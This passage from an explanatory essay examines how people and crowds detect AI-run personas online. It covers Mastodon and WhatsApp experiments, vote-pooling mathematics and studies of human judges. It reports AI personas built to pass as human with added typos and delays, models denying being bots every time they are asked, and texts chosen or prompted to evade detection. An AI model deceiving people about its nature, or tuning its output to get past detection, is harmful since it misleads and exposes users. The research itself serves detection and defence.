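where the two *P*s are the distributions of whole transcripts with a human and with an AI. A reader has to accept whatever distance a finished text happens to provide, but a questioner can choose π to make the distance as large as possible. Questions that respond to earlier answers can never do worse than a fixed list in principle, because the questioner could always ignore the answers and follow the list. On a forum, someone could ask a persona in June about a story it told in March.

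In practice, this advantage depends on asking good questions. The extra ten minutes in Jones and Bergen's longer test helped judges only a little, if at all.

### Four days on Mastodon

*LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024) describes an early attempt to observe people and AI-run personas together for longer. The researchers ran three four-day rounds at the University of Notre Dame on a private server of Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. They wrote ten characters and had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2 each play all ten, making 30 bots. Students discussed political news with the bots without knowing how many there were. After each round, they selected the accounts they believed to be bots, and could look back through the discussions while choosing. The researchers received 36 survey forms from 26 people.

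Participants were right about other accounts only 42% of the time. Scoring below a coin toss doesn't mean their judgments were backwards. They caught only 21% to 25% of the bots, depending on the model. Radivojevic and colleagues also report a "false negative rate" of 55%, which must be a share of all judgments, since participants missed more than three quarters of the bots. These figures are enough to reconstruct roughly what happened in every 100 judgments.

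| | Flagged as a bot | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 16 | 55 | 71 |
| Human | 3 | 26 | 29 |

About 71% of the judged accounts were bots, so flagging every account would have given 71% accuracy, and flagging none would have given 29%. The participants flagged only about 19% of the accounts. Flagging that many at random would have given about 37% accuracy, so their 42% was slightly better than chance and shows some ability to recognize bots. About 84% of the accounts they flagged were bots, and they flagged only about one human in ten.

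Each four-day round produced little evidence about any one bot. The researchers posted news items twice a day, and each bot replied to each item in at most 280 characters. That comes to eight replies per round, or roughly 400 words, which is less than two typical comments from the Zurich experiment. Only a minority of the bots then joined the discussions, 25% in the first round and 5% in the last.

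The bots also had no memory of earlier conversations. This could have exposed them, because an account that can't recall what it said before will eventually contradict itself, but with so few exchanges they had little opportunity to do so. The human participants were playing characters from the same descriptions as the bots, which may have made their posts less consistent and less natural than usual, and therefore harder to tell from the bots' posts.

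The participants' comments suggest that they compared posts, since they mentioned replies that kept the same rigid structure, perfect grammar, and too many emojis and hashtags. The choice of character affected detection far more than the choice of model. One character, an optimistic and humorous account aimed at young voters, had an F1 score of 59%, while two young women who wrote about politics and society had 13%. Each four-day round had a survey only at the end, so the experiment can't show whether anybody judged better on the fourth day than on the first.

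### A week on WhatsApp

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested much closer contact in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks or months winning a victim's trust by text message before asking for money. The researchers told participants they would get to know two people over WhatsApp, and asked them to chat with each for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One partner was a person from the university who had trained for the role, and the other was an AI. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

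The AI was far better equipped than the Mastodon bots. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote its messages in the character of a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi. Every morning the system gave the model the last 20 messages and summaries of the previous days. Other parts of the program split long replies into several texts, added typos, delayed answers by minutes and kept the persona offline at night. If a participant went silent, the program could restart the conversation.

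By the end of the week, participants trusted the AI more than the human partner on the study's combined scale. They had sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. When each partner recommended a harmless app, 46% installed the one from the AI and 18% the one from the human. Part of this gap may be because the human partners were doing the job during working hours and may have been less attentive than an actual friend or scammer.

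Some participants became suspicious, usually because the partner seemed to know too much, but nearly all of them talked themselves out of it. One asked the partner whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the AI forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, participants accepted an excuse such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today." Forgetting a name after several days of chatting is some evidence that the partner is an AI, but the participants liked him and gave it no weight.

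Asking directly wouldn't have helped either. Gressel and colleagues tried five versions of the question "Are you a bot?" on three companies' models, 20 times each, with the persona's instructions in place. The models denied being bots every time. People deny it too, so a denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does little to distinguish a bot from a person.

After the week ended, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants then picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, with participants reinterpreting oddities they had overlooked or explained away. Hindsight bias may well explain why people felt they should have known, but it can't explain why so many were right. Someone with no information would pick correctly half the time, and the chance of at least 20 of 22 such people being right is about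 1 in 16,500. The conversations must have contained enough evidence to tell the two partners apart, but the participants hadn't used it because they had no reason to ask whether either partner was an AI.

Participants may not have needed a week to gather this evidence. They might have done just as well after the first day, but the researchers didn't ask them to choose then. With only 22 people, the share who can make the right choice could be from about 71% to 99%. Participants also had a real person to compare the AI with, and when they chose, they knew that exactly one of the two was a machine. A forum member who has exchanged messages with a persona for months has neither advantage.

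## When a vote beats a single judge and when it makes things worse

When one forum member has doubts about an account, others usually do too. Putting the question to a vote might settle it when no single member could, but it might also turn a common misconception into an official finding. Simple probability shows when to expect each outcome.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about when a jury's majority is more reliable than a single juror. It applies when there are two possible verdicts, every judge is right with the same probability *p*, and the judges are independent, meaning that their mistakes are unrelated. If the number of judges *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

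P(*n*) = sum over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n* of [*n*! ÷ (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where *k* is the number of judges who are right. With five judges who are right 60% of the time, exactly three are right in 34.6% of cases, exactly four in 25.9% and all five in 7.8%. The majority is therefore right about 68% of the time.

As more judges join, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if *p* is above one half and falls toward zero if *p* is below one half.

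| Each judge is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 35% | 21% | 5% |
| 52% | 54% | 58% | 66% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |

The top row is plausible. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 1,095 people each read two threads saved from the Mastodon experiment at Notre Dame, with five replies per thread, and selected the replies that seemed to come from bots. They were right 42% of the time, the same as the students who had taken part in the discussions. By the theorem, a majority vote among 25 such people would be right about a fifth of the time, less often than one of them alone or a coin toss.

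However, the theorem assumes that *p* is the same for every account. People who are usually right about humans and usually wrong about bots can also have an overall accuracy of 42%, and their vote can still work with the right threshold for labeling an account a bot.

### How many votes should it take?

Suppose each judge flags 40% of AI-run accounts and 10% of human ones. If half of all accounts are AI-run, a single judge correctly classifies 40% of the AI-run accounts and 90% of the human ones, or 65% overall. If 25 independent judges vote on each account, an AI-run account gets ten flags on average and a human account gets two or three, so the totals are usually far apart. But a majority vote would still miss most AI-run accounts, because few accounts of either kind get the 13 flags it requires.

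| Flags needed, out of 25 | AI-run accounts flagged | Human accounts flagged | Accuracy, half AI-run | Precision, 10% AI-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | nearly 100% | 46% | 77% | 19% |
| 6 | 97% | 3% | 97% | 76% |
| 7 | 93% | 1% | 96% | 92% |
| 9 | 73% | 0.05% | 86% | 99% |
| 13 (majority) | 15% | almost none | 58% | nearly 100% |
| One judge alone | 40% | 10% | 65% | 31% |

The majority vote is less accurate than a single judge, even though the judges are independent and each can tell the two kinds of account apart to some degree. The majority rule discards most of the information in the votes. With a threshold of six flags instead, the same votes identify nearly every account correctly.

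The Mastodon experiment shows how much the voting threshold could matter. In the reconstruction given earlier, participants flagged about 16 of every 71 bots and 3 of every 29 humans. If 25 independent judges flagged accounts at those rates, a majority vote would catch almost no bots and be right about 29% of the time, which is the share of accounts that were human. Flagging every account with at least four votes would catch 85% of the bots and be right about 82% of the time, but it would also flag a quarter of the humans. These figures are optimistic, because some of the characters in that experiment were much harder to recognize than others. Still, if the threshold is too high, a crowd could find no bots even when its members have some ability to recognize them. One crowd of paid workers missed most of the fake profiles it was shown.

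The best threshold follows from the rule for combining odds. Let *r* be each judge's recall, *f* the false positive rate, *b* the base rate, and *c* the cost of wrongly flagging a person relative to the cost of missing a persona. If *k* of *n* judges flag an account, it pays to act when

[*b*/(1 − *b*)] × (*r*/*f*)^*k* × [(1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*)]^(*n* − *k*) > *c*

With the judges in the table, each flag multiplies the odds that an account is AI-run by 4, and each judge who doesn't flag it multiplies them by two thirds. If half of all accounts are AI-run and both errors are equally bad, it takes six flags to justify calling an account AI-run, because five leave the odds at 0.3 to 1 and six raise them to 1.8 to 1. The threshold rises to seven flags when only 10% of accounts are AI-run, and to nine when 1% are. It is also nine at a base rate of 10% if wrongly accusing a person is ten times as bad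 as missing a persona.

People disagree about whether it is worse to call a human a bot or a bot a human. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, surveyed 731 visitors to the Botometer website in 2018. As a group they worried equally about the two errors, but occasional users worried more about calling a human a bot. A forum therefore has to judge how bad each error is when it sets its threshold, and it also has to know roughly how often its members flag human accounts and AI-run ones.

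### Giving better judges more weight

So far every vote has counted the same. If some judges are more reliable than others, the best rule adds up their votes with the weight

*w* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

for a judge who is right with probability *p* about both kinds of account. The logarithm appears because each independent verdict multiplies the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying. Using natural logarithms, a judge who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41 and one who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. Five 60% judges add up to only 2.03, so the 90% judge should prevail even when all five disagree. It takes six to overrule the 90% judge.

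The earlier panel of four 60% judges and one 90% judge reached about 79% by simple majority. The right weights raise that to 90%, which is only the best judge's own accuracy, because the other four can never outvote that judge. Adding four more 60% judges raises the weighted vote to just 90.3%, while a simple majority of the nine is right about 80% of the time. Weighting mainly keeps weaker judges from outvoting a good one, and when one judge is far better than everyone else, it adds little to that judge's own accuracy.

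A judge who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the vote counts their verdict as evidence for the opposite. In the five-minute tests at San Diego, judges were right in 27% of games against GPT-4.5, which gives a weight of about −1. The same judges were right 77% of the time against the old chatbot ELIZA, which gives a weight of 1.2. Reversing their verdicts would have improved accuracy against GPT-4.5 but reduced it against ELIZA, so a weight learned on one kind of persona may be badly wrong for another.

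Giving confident judges more weight can make a vote worse if they have had no feedback on their accuracy. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested 254 Czech speakers on pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Half of the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right. The other half did not, and they made the most errors when they felt most confident. Feedback largely removed this problem and also improved accuracy, but forum members seldom find out whether an account they suspected was AI-run.

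In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each judge's reliability without knowing the correct answers. They developed it for doctors who assess the same patients differently. A computer first takes the majority verdict on every case as a provisional answer. It scores each judge against those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the judges who scored well, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

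Rates of agreement can reveal how accurate each judge is, because independent judges can agree more often than chance only by being right. Suppose that Ana and Ben agree on 74% of accounts, Ana and Cleo on 58%, and Ben and Cleo on 56%, and that each judge is equally accurate on AI-run and human-run accounts. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. For independent judges, each result is the product of the pair's skills, where a judge's skill is 2*p* − 1 and *p* is the share of accounts the judge gets right. Ana's skill squared is 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12 = 0.64, so her skill is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. By the same steps, Ben is right 80% of the time and Cleo 60%.

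But 0.64 is also the square of −0.8, so the agreement rates would be the same if all three judges had reversed every verdict and Ana were right 10% of the time. The method works only if most judges do better than guessing. If most of them mistake casual spelling for proof of a human, it will give them high reliability ratings and give low ones to the few who recognize the AI. A forum could guard against this by including test accounts whose authorship it knows.

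### When judges make the same mistakes

All of these calculations treat the judges as independent, and that is usually the least realistic assumption. Suppose any two judges' votes on accounts of the same kind have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means that the votes are unrelated and 1 that they are always the same. If σ² is the variance of a single vote, the variance of the average of *n* votes is

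σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] ÷ *n*

An average of *m* independent votes would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the crowd is worth:

*m* = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

If the correlation between votes is 0.2, then 25 votes are equivalent to about 4.3 independent ones. A thousand votes are equivalent to just under 5, and no crowd can exceed 5, because *m* never rises above 1/*ρ*.

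The formula describes how much the vote count varies, so it is only a rough guide to accuracy. Suppose each judge has a 75% chance of being right on 70% of accounts and a 25% chance on the other 30%, for an overall accuracy of 60%. This difference in difficulty alone produces a correlation of about 0.22 between judges.

| | Easier accounts (70%) | Harder accounts (30%) | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
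| One judge right | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| Majority of 5 right | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Majority of 25 right | 99.7% | 0.3% | 70% |

Independent judges with the same average accuracy would reach 85% with 25 votes. Here the crowd levels off at 70%, because adding votes only makes its verdict more likely to match what most people already think about each account. On the harder accounts the crowd is almost always wrong, while a single judge would be right a quarter of the time. Judges share the same error on these accounts, and someone who designs a persona to fool the typical reader is trying to create such an account.

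### The wrong cues that people share

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) is the best-known evidence that people make the same errors when judging AI-written text. In six experiments, 4,600 people read self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and holiday hosts' profiles. Some came from real profiles and others from language models of the GPT-3 generation. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source only 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for right answers or giving them immediate feedback made little difference.

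The participants agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by guessing, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their accuracy of 52% could account for a kappa of only about 0.002, so nearly all of the agreement must have come from something other than correct detection. To find out what it was, Jakesch and colleagues compared the features of the texts with people's verdicts.

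| Feature of the text | Participants took it as a sign of | It was in fact a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or repetitive content | AI | AI |
| Grammatical problems | AI | a person |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | AI | a person |
| First-person language, family topics | a person | neither |

If we treat the kappa of 0.07 as the correlation *ρ*, 25 of these votes are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a majority would be right around 55% of the time. The judges' low accuracy limits the majority more than the weak correlation between their votes does. With judges this close to guessing, a majority of 25 independent votes would still be right only 58% of the time.

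The shared cues matter more when somebody exploits them. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which texts people would take for human, then used it to select AI-written texts. Participants judged 65.7% of the selected texts to be human, but only 51.7% of the texts people had written. If 25 independent judges with these tendencies took a majority vote, they would call the AI texts human about 95% of the time and the human texts human about 57% of the time, widening the gap from 14 percentage points to about 38.

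One result in the same paper favours pooling. Two or three other people read each text and marked whether it was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without having to say who wrote it. A rule that called a text AI-written if at least a third of them found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, seven points better than the people who had been asked directly whether AI wrote it. Those people could also see the useful clues, but mixed them with misleading ones.

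### Have the cues changed since ChatGPT?

Those experiments predate ChatGPT. People have since read a great deal of AI-written text, but this doesn't seem to have made the average reader good at identifying it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that people in general still don't reliably beat chance, and that they do worse with text than with images or voices.

Beliefs about grammar have persisted, though they now conflict more. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked four people who had little experience with AI writing to judge 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. They still believed that people write more correctly than models, when the opposite was true. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) again found that people reading advice about diabetes misplaced their trust in grammar,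 and also in apparent human traits. But in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, a survey of school and university students in Vermont by Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), some students named mistakes as a sign of AI and others named the absence of mistakes.

If half the judges treat mistakes as a sign of AI and the other half treat the absence of mistakes as one, their errors are less correlated and partly cancel in a vote. Voting then avoids one shared error, but it adds no information about who wrote the text.

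Other cues are now widely shared. Students in Vermont mostly agreed that em-dashes and a neutral, unemotional tone are signs of AI. Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers also attributed neutral writing to AI, so they wrongly flagged many human articles. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) tested whether readers could tell machine translations from human ones. General theories about AI, including the one about em-dashes, appeared in 5 of 17 correct guesses and 5 of 13 wrong ones. Thirty guesses are slim evidence, but they give no reason to trust the theories. Concrete faults in the text, such as phrases translated word for word, were more often behind correct guesses.

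The cues people share also depend on where they read. Morgenstern and colleagues examined 11,882 tags that editors of the English Wikipedia had placed on pages they believed to contain AI-written text. The editors usually complained of a promotional or enthusiastic tone, nearly the reverse of what the students said. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people often flag writing because it doesn't suit its setting. Neutral writing suits an encyclopedia but not a chat between friends. Members of a forum share an idea of what suits it, so they are likely to suspect the same newcomers, including humans who haven't yet learned how people there write.

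The Wikipedia tags also show that many flags may contain few independent judgments. Three editors placed 70% of the tags. Among editors who gave reasons, the share citing a shared list of signs or a noticeboard instead of anything in the text rose over the first nine months of 2026 to more than 80%. If the list is accurate, it will make each editor a better judge, but it will also make their remaining mistakes more alike, because a person whose natural style matches the list will look suspicious to everyone who uses it. Morgenstern and colleagues did not test whether the tags were right, so the net effect is unknown.

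### Partisan suspicion

Politics could be another source of shared error, because people may more readily believe that a political opponent is a machine. An experiment described earlier found this tendency among Americans judging Twitter profiles, and several others have found it too, though not always in the same form.

In *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 656 people to distinguish bots with political personas from human users. Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, and Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots. A mixed crowd would therefore be less likely than Republicans alone to trust conservative bots, and less likely than Democrats alone to flag conservative humans as bots.

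The results in Wischnewski's doctoral thesis, *Misinformation on social media* (2022), are less uniform. In the first of two experiments with invented Twitter profiles, sharing a profile's politics did not significantly change whether participants as a whole called it a bot. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner also note in *You are a Bot!* (2023) that the main hypothesis failed. The expected bias appeared among younger people who knew about bots and spent more time on social media. In the second experiment, with 223 American Twitter users, like-minded profiles did seem more human. The University of Duisburg-Essen's announcement (2021) described the first experiment more simply, saying that supporters of each party tended to suspect the other side's content. It also said that participants mostly used bot-detection software to confirm opinions they already held, so giving a crowd the same tool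 may not make it much more objective.

Lüders, Reiss and colleagues (2025), in *Not our kind of crowd!*, asked 619 people to tell human profiles from bots and found that party leanings explained systematic errors. This and earlier experiments make partisan bias likely, but its size seems to depend on the judges and the profiles.

Voting can amplify even a moderate bias. Suppose each judge on a forum wrongly flags 10% of human accounts that share their politics and 30% of those that don't, and a crowd of 25 labels an account as AI if at least six judges flag it. If 20 of the judges belong to one party, the crowd would mislabel about 12% of that party's human members and 67% of the other party's. The average judge's error rates for the two groups are 14% and 26%, so voting widens the gap from 12 points to 55. A crowd split almost evenly between the parties would have similar error rates for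 both, but it would still mislabel 36% to 40% of humans, so the forum would also need to require more than six flags.

Judges may be voting on different questions. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* notes that people use the word "bot" for anything from a spammer or a fake profile to a fully automated account. Some use it as an insult, so a count of the people who call an account a bot can overstate how many think a language model wrote its posts.

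### Whom Botometer's users suspected

A private check is a better sign of real doubt than a public accusation, which is easily confused with an insult. Elmas's study of the Botometer logs covers nearly 1.2 million private checks of about 835,000 Twitter accounts between September 2020 and June 2023. He removed bulk requests from researchers and programs, the great majority of the total, to leave people looking up individual accounts.

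The accounts users checked often didn't fit the stereotype of a bot. The typical one was almost four years old, twice the age of the typical Twitter account, and had nearly four times as many followers. Names ending in a long string of digits, which many people take as a sign of a bot, were hardly more common than usual. Political, promotional and cryptocurrency accounts were overrepresented. Fans of Korean pop music, who post a lot and often repeat themselves, were among the least checked. Elmas suggests that people may respond more to what an account promotes than to how automated it looks, though English-speaking users may just see few Korean pop accounts.

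Shared error would produce this pattern, but accounts that many people suspected were also more likely to be bots. Elmas looked at 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on a single day. Botometer gave 28% of them a high bot score (0.8 or above on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 16.5% of all checked accounts. By August 2026, Twitter had suspended 22% of the 801, compared with an estimated 13% of all checked accounts. The difference remained after Elmas allowed for bot scores, followers and political content.

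Still, the number of checks an account received was only loosely related to its score. Accounts with 50 or more checks had a median score of 0.62, and those with a single check had a median of 0.34, but the correlation across all accounts was only 0.05. On one day in August 2022, when Elon Musk's legal dispute with Twitter over the number of bots was in the news, 217 people checked his account, which scored 0.30. On another day, 36 people checked an academic's account, which scored 0.11. Many people also checked accounts that mostly argued in replies, and these scored lower than accounts that mostly reposted other people's messages. In such cases, many people may have checked an account because of the same news story or argument, so their suspicions would not have been independent.

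The logs are an imperfect record of votes, because a check shows that somebody was curious, not that they had reached a verdict. It is also unclear how many people saw an account and felt no need to check it. Ten checks are strong evidence if twenty people saw the account, but almost none if a million did. Accounts with repeated checks had over five times as many followers as those with one, so some of the repeated checks reflect a larger audience rather than stronger suspicion. Botometer's scores are also a program's estimates, and accounts can be suspended for many kinds of misconduct. The period ended before accounts run by modern language models became common.

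### Judges who make different mistakes

A crowd could share fewer errors if its judges had different politics, backgrounds or reading habits, or saw different evidence. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.2, a crowd of 25 is equivalent to 4.3 independent judges. If the 25 come instead from five groups of five, with the same correlation within each group and none between groups, they are equivalent to almost 14.

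Independence can make up for lower skill. Three independent judges who are each right 65% of the time are right 72% of the time by majority vote, while three judges who are each right 70% of the time but always agree stay at 70%. A forum that already has two experienced moderators with the same habits may therefore gain more from a less skilled outsider than from a third moderator like them.

The judges in a study by Russell and colleagues did have different weaknesses. All five often used language models for writing, and they judged 300 articles, half of them AI-written. One relied too much on informal language as a sign of a human author. This judge caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's later o1-Pro, and none when o1-Pro had instructions to sound more human. Another relied on words that ChatGPT overuses. That judge did worst on articles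 by Claude, and also wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that set. The others mostly got these articles right, and the majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, which was AI-written.

If the five judges had made their errors independently, at the rates Russell and colleagues report for each kind of article, the majority would have missed about one AI-written article. The actual result fits this, although so few mistakes can't rule out some correlation between the judges' errors. The judges read whole articles of up to a thousand words, written by models that are now old, so the near-perfect score may not carry over to short posts by current models.

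Differences in outlook would not have made the inexperienced readers in the same study reliable as a group. They flagged 57% of the AI-written articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, so each verdict contained very little information. Even with completely unrelated errors and the best possible voting threshold, a group of 25 such readers would be right only about 60% of the time.

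## What happened when separate judgments were pooled

The calculations so far mostly use hypothetical judges. Few researchers have collected many people's verdicts on the same accounts and counted them, and the most thorough attempt dates from 2012.

### Fake profiles on Renren and Facebook

In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues studied whether a social network could pay strangers to find its fake accounts, which security researchers call Sybils. They collected profiles from Renren, then the largest social network in China, and from Facebook in the United States and India. Renren's security team supplied fake profiles it had banned. On Facebook, the researchers looked for profiles whose photographs also appeared elsewhere on the web, and counted one as fake if it disappeared within six weeks. They found genuine profiles among friends of friends of people in their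 laboratory and checked them by hand.

The judges could see each person's basic information, photo albums and wall, where friends leave messages. Genuine Renren profiles averaged 165 wall posts and 302 photos, compared with 30 and 22 for fake ones, so having few posts and photos was a clue that a profile was fake.

The "experts" were computer science professors and graduate students. The paid workers came from crowdsourcing websites and earned about a cent per profile. Communications undergraduates took part for course credit. Everyone judged alone, and the researchers classified a profile as fake if at least half of a group's votes were for "fake".

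| Profiles | Judges | Profiles per judge | Real users wrongly flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renren (100 fake, 100 real) | 24 experts | 100 | 0% | 3% |
| Renren | 418 paid workers | 10 | 0% | 63% |
| Facebook US (32 fake, 50 real) | 40 experts | 50 | 0% | 9.4% |
| Facebook US | 299 paid workers | 12 | 2% | 18.7% |
| Facebook US | 198 students | 25 | 2% | 6.25% |
| Facebook India (50 fake, 50 real) | 20 experts | 100 | 0% | 16% |
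| Facebook India | 342 paid workers | 12 | 0% | 50% |

Pooling protected real users very well. Individual judges made some false accusations, though nine in ten wrongly flagged fewer than 20% of the real profiles they saw. After the vote, no group flagged more than one real user in fifty. Still, finding no false accusations among 100 real profiles is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. If the Chinese crowd had that rate and only 1% of accounts were fake, nearly nine in ten of the accounts it flagged would belong to real people. Wang and colleagues planned to avoid this by sending the crowd only profiles that software or other users had already singled out.

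The same Chinese crowd missed 63 of the 100 fakes. It judged 68.5% of all the profiles correctly, while half of its members had scored 65% or lower. Pooling about 21 votes per profile therefore improved only modestly on the typical member's score. A typical Chinese expert working alone did much better than the crowd, since half of the experts scored at least 90%.

Wang and colleagues' analysis of crowd size doesn't quite support their claim that pooling lowered both kinds of error. They added the paid workers' votes one at a time in random order and recalculated the verdicts. False positives stopped falling after about four votes. Misses stayed level among the American workers and rose slightly among the Chinese and Indian ones, as the jury theorem predicts when most judges mistake a fake for a real person. A lower threshold might have caught more fakes, and there was some room to try one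 because no real users had been flagged.

The Chinese experts also relied more on the wall, which accounted for 57% of the reasons they gave for calling a profile fake, compared with 31% for the paid workers. Several experts mentioned messages such as "do I know you?" and "why did you send me a friend request?", written by people who had been in contact with the account. A judge who had never met the user could benefit from doubts that others had expressed long before, but only by reading back far enough to find them.

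### Removing the weakest workers

More votes didn't reduce the misses, so Wang and colleagues kept only the workers who had been right at least 70% of the time. Misses then fell to 10% or less in all three countries, about as low as the experts'. The researchers suggest that a social network could screen workers continuously by mixing in profiles it already knows to be real or fake.

That result is probably inflated, because the researchers selected workers and scored them on the same answers, which guarantees some improvement. Ten profiles are also too few to measure a worker's skill reliably. Someone who is right 60% of the time in the long run has a 38% chance of scoring 70% or more. Skill did vary, however. If all 418 Chinese workers had been right 60% of the time, about 19 would have reached 90% by luck, but 75 workers reached it. Wang and colleagues checked whether these 75 had simply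 seen the easy fakes, and found that together they had seen 97% of all the fakes on Renren. This suggests that easy fakes don't explain the high scores, but it doesn't show that someone who got nine out of ten would do so again.

They then designed a two-layer system that excludes workers with an accuracy below 60% and reserves the few above 90% for doubtful profiles. Five of the remaining workers vote on each profile. If between a fifth and a half of them call it fake, two of the reserved workers also review it, so a single suspicious vote can be enough to get a profile a second look. Otherwise the first vote stands. The best version used about six votes per profile on average, missed 0.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of real users. The researchers estimated that, with workers paid a dollar an hour, it could handle the 12,000 daily user reports of Tuenti, a Spanish social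 network, for $400 a day.

However, those error rates come from a simulation with 2,000 imaginary profiles, not from a real crowd. Each worker's chance of being right was based on their results in the study, so a worker who had been right 80% of the time would be right 80% of the time on any profile. No profile was therefore hard for everyone, which removed the shared error that limits real crowds. The real votes had plenty of shared error, with some fakes fooling most of the paid workers and a few fooling the experts too. Even the selected workers missed up to 10% of the fakes, although they had the advantage of being scored on the same answers used to select them.

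All of these fakes also predate language models. People or simple scripts ran them, with borrowed photographs and sparse walls, and other users sometimes asked them who they were. A model can fill a wall with plausible conversation and answer such questions. The Facebook fakes were accounts that had already disappeared, most likely because Facebook removed them, so the test excluded any that were good enough to stay up. The study is useful evidence about how votes on whole profiles combine, but we can infer little about present-day personas from its recall figures.

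### Five readers and 300 articles

The best result for text by language models comes from five readers whose majority vote was wrong about one article in 300. Russell and colleagues gave them five sets of 60 articles. Half of each set came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half from the same headlines at about the same length. For the third set, GPT-4o also paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. For the last set, the researchers paid the readers to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guide and told o1-Pro to avoid those clues. The table gives the number of mistakes in each set, calculated from the published rates.

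| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro with the guide | Total | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 36 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 25 | 31 | 64 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
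| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 99.3% | 0% |

The average reader made 28 mistakes and the best reader made 12, but the panel's vote was wrong once. By contrast, the Chinese crowd on Renren did not do better than its best member.

But the experienced readers' vote beat inexperienced readers mostly because of who was voting. The inexperienced readers in the same study were right about 52% of the time on the first set of articles. The five experienced readers averaged 95% on the same articles, and their vote was right on all 60. Choosing experienced readers therefore added about 42 percentage points, and pooling their votes added another five.

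Pooling helped more when the articles got harder. On the last set, the average reader made ten mistakes in 60, and the vote made none. Paraphrasing made little difference. The five readers together made 14 mistakes on the paraphrased articles and 16 on GPT-4o's unaltered ones. Paraphrasing seems to have left in the words that people associate with ChatGPT, since the readers mentioned such words even more often than before.

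Relying on the best reader instead of the vote would have required knowing who that was. After the first set, reader 2 was the obvious choice, with a single mistake, but then made 35 mistakes in the other 240 articles. Reader 4, who did best on those 240 with eight mistakes, had been the second worst on the first set. The vote made one mistake on the same 240 articles and didn't require anyone to guess which reader would cope best with the next model.

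One of the five readers was the only good performer in a five-person pilot. To find the other four, Russell and colleagues recruited ten freelancers who often used language models and had worked as editors or writers. The freelancers had to get four out of five difficult articles right, and then at least 54 of the 60 in the first set. Five passed the first test, and four of those passed the second. Since six of the ten failed, frequent use of chatbots alone isn't a sufficient qualification. The first set was also used to select readers, so they were bound to do well on it, and the other four sets are a fairer test. Passing didn't guarantee good results later, since Reader 3 passed with exactly 54 and then missed 55 of the 60 articles by o1-Pro.

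The panel misjudged only one article, which o1-Pro wrote about a telescope that might find a hidden planet. Three of the five readers relied mainly on vocabulary and sentence structure, and did not find enough there to call it AI-written. Three readers who use the same method are enough to decide a five-person vote.

Some of the panel's clues may be missing on a forum. The readers mentioned quotations in 22% of their explanations and conclusions in 13%, and a short forum reply may contain neither. A persona offers many posts to compare, but reading them is slow. Russell and colleagues estimate that 60 articles took a reader six to eight hours. Two hundred comments of typical length in the Zurich experiment contain about as many words, so five readers would need about 30 to 40 hours in total for one account.

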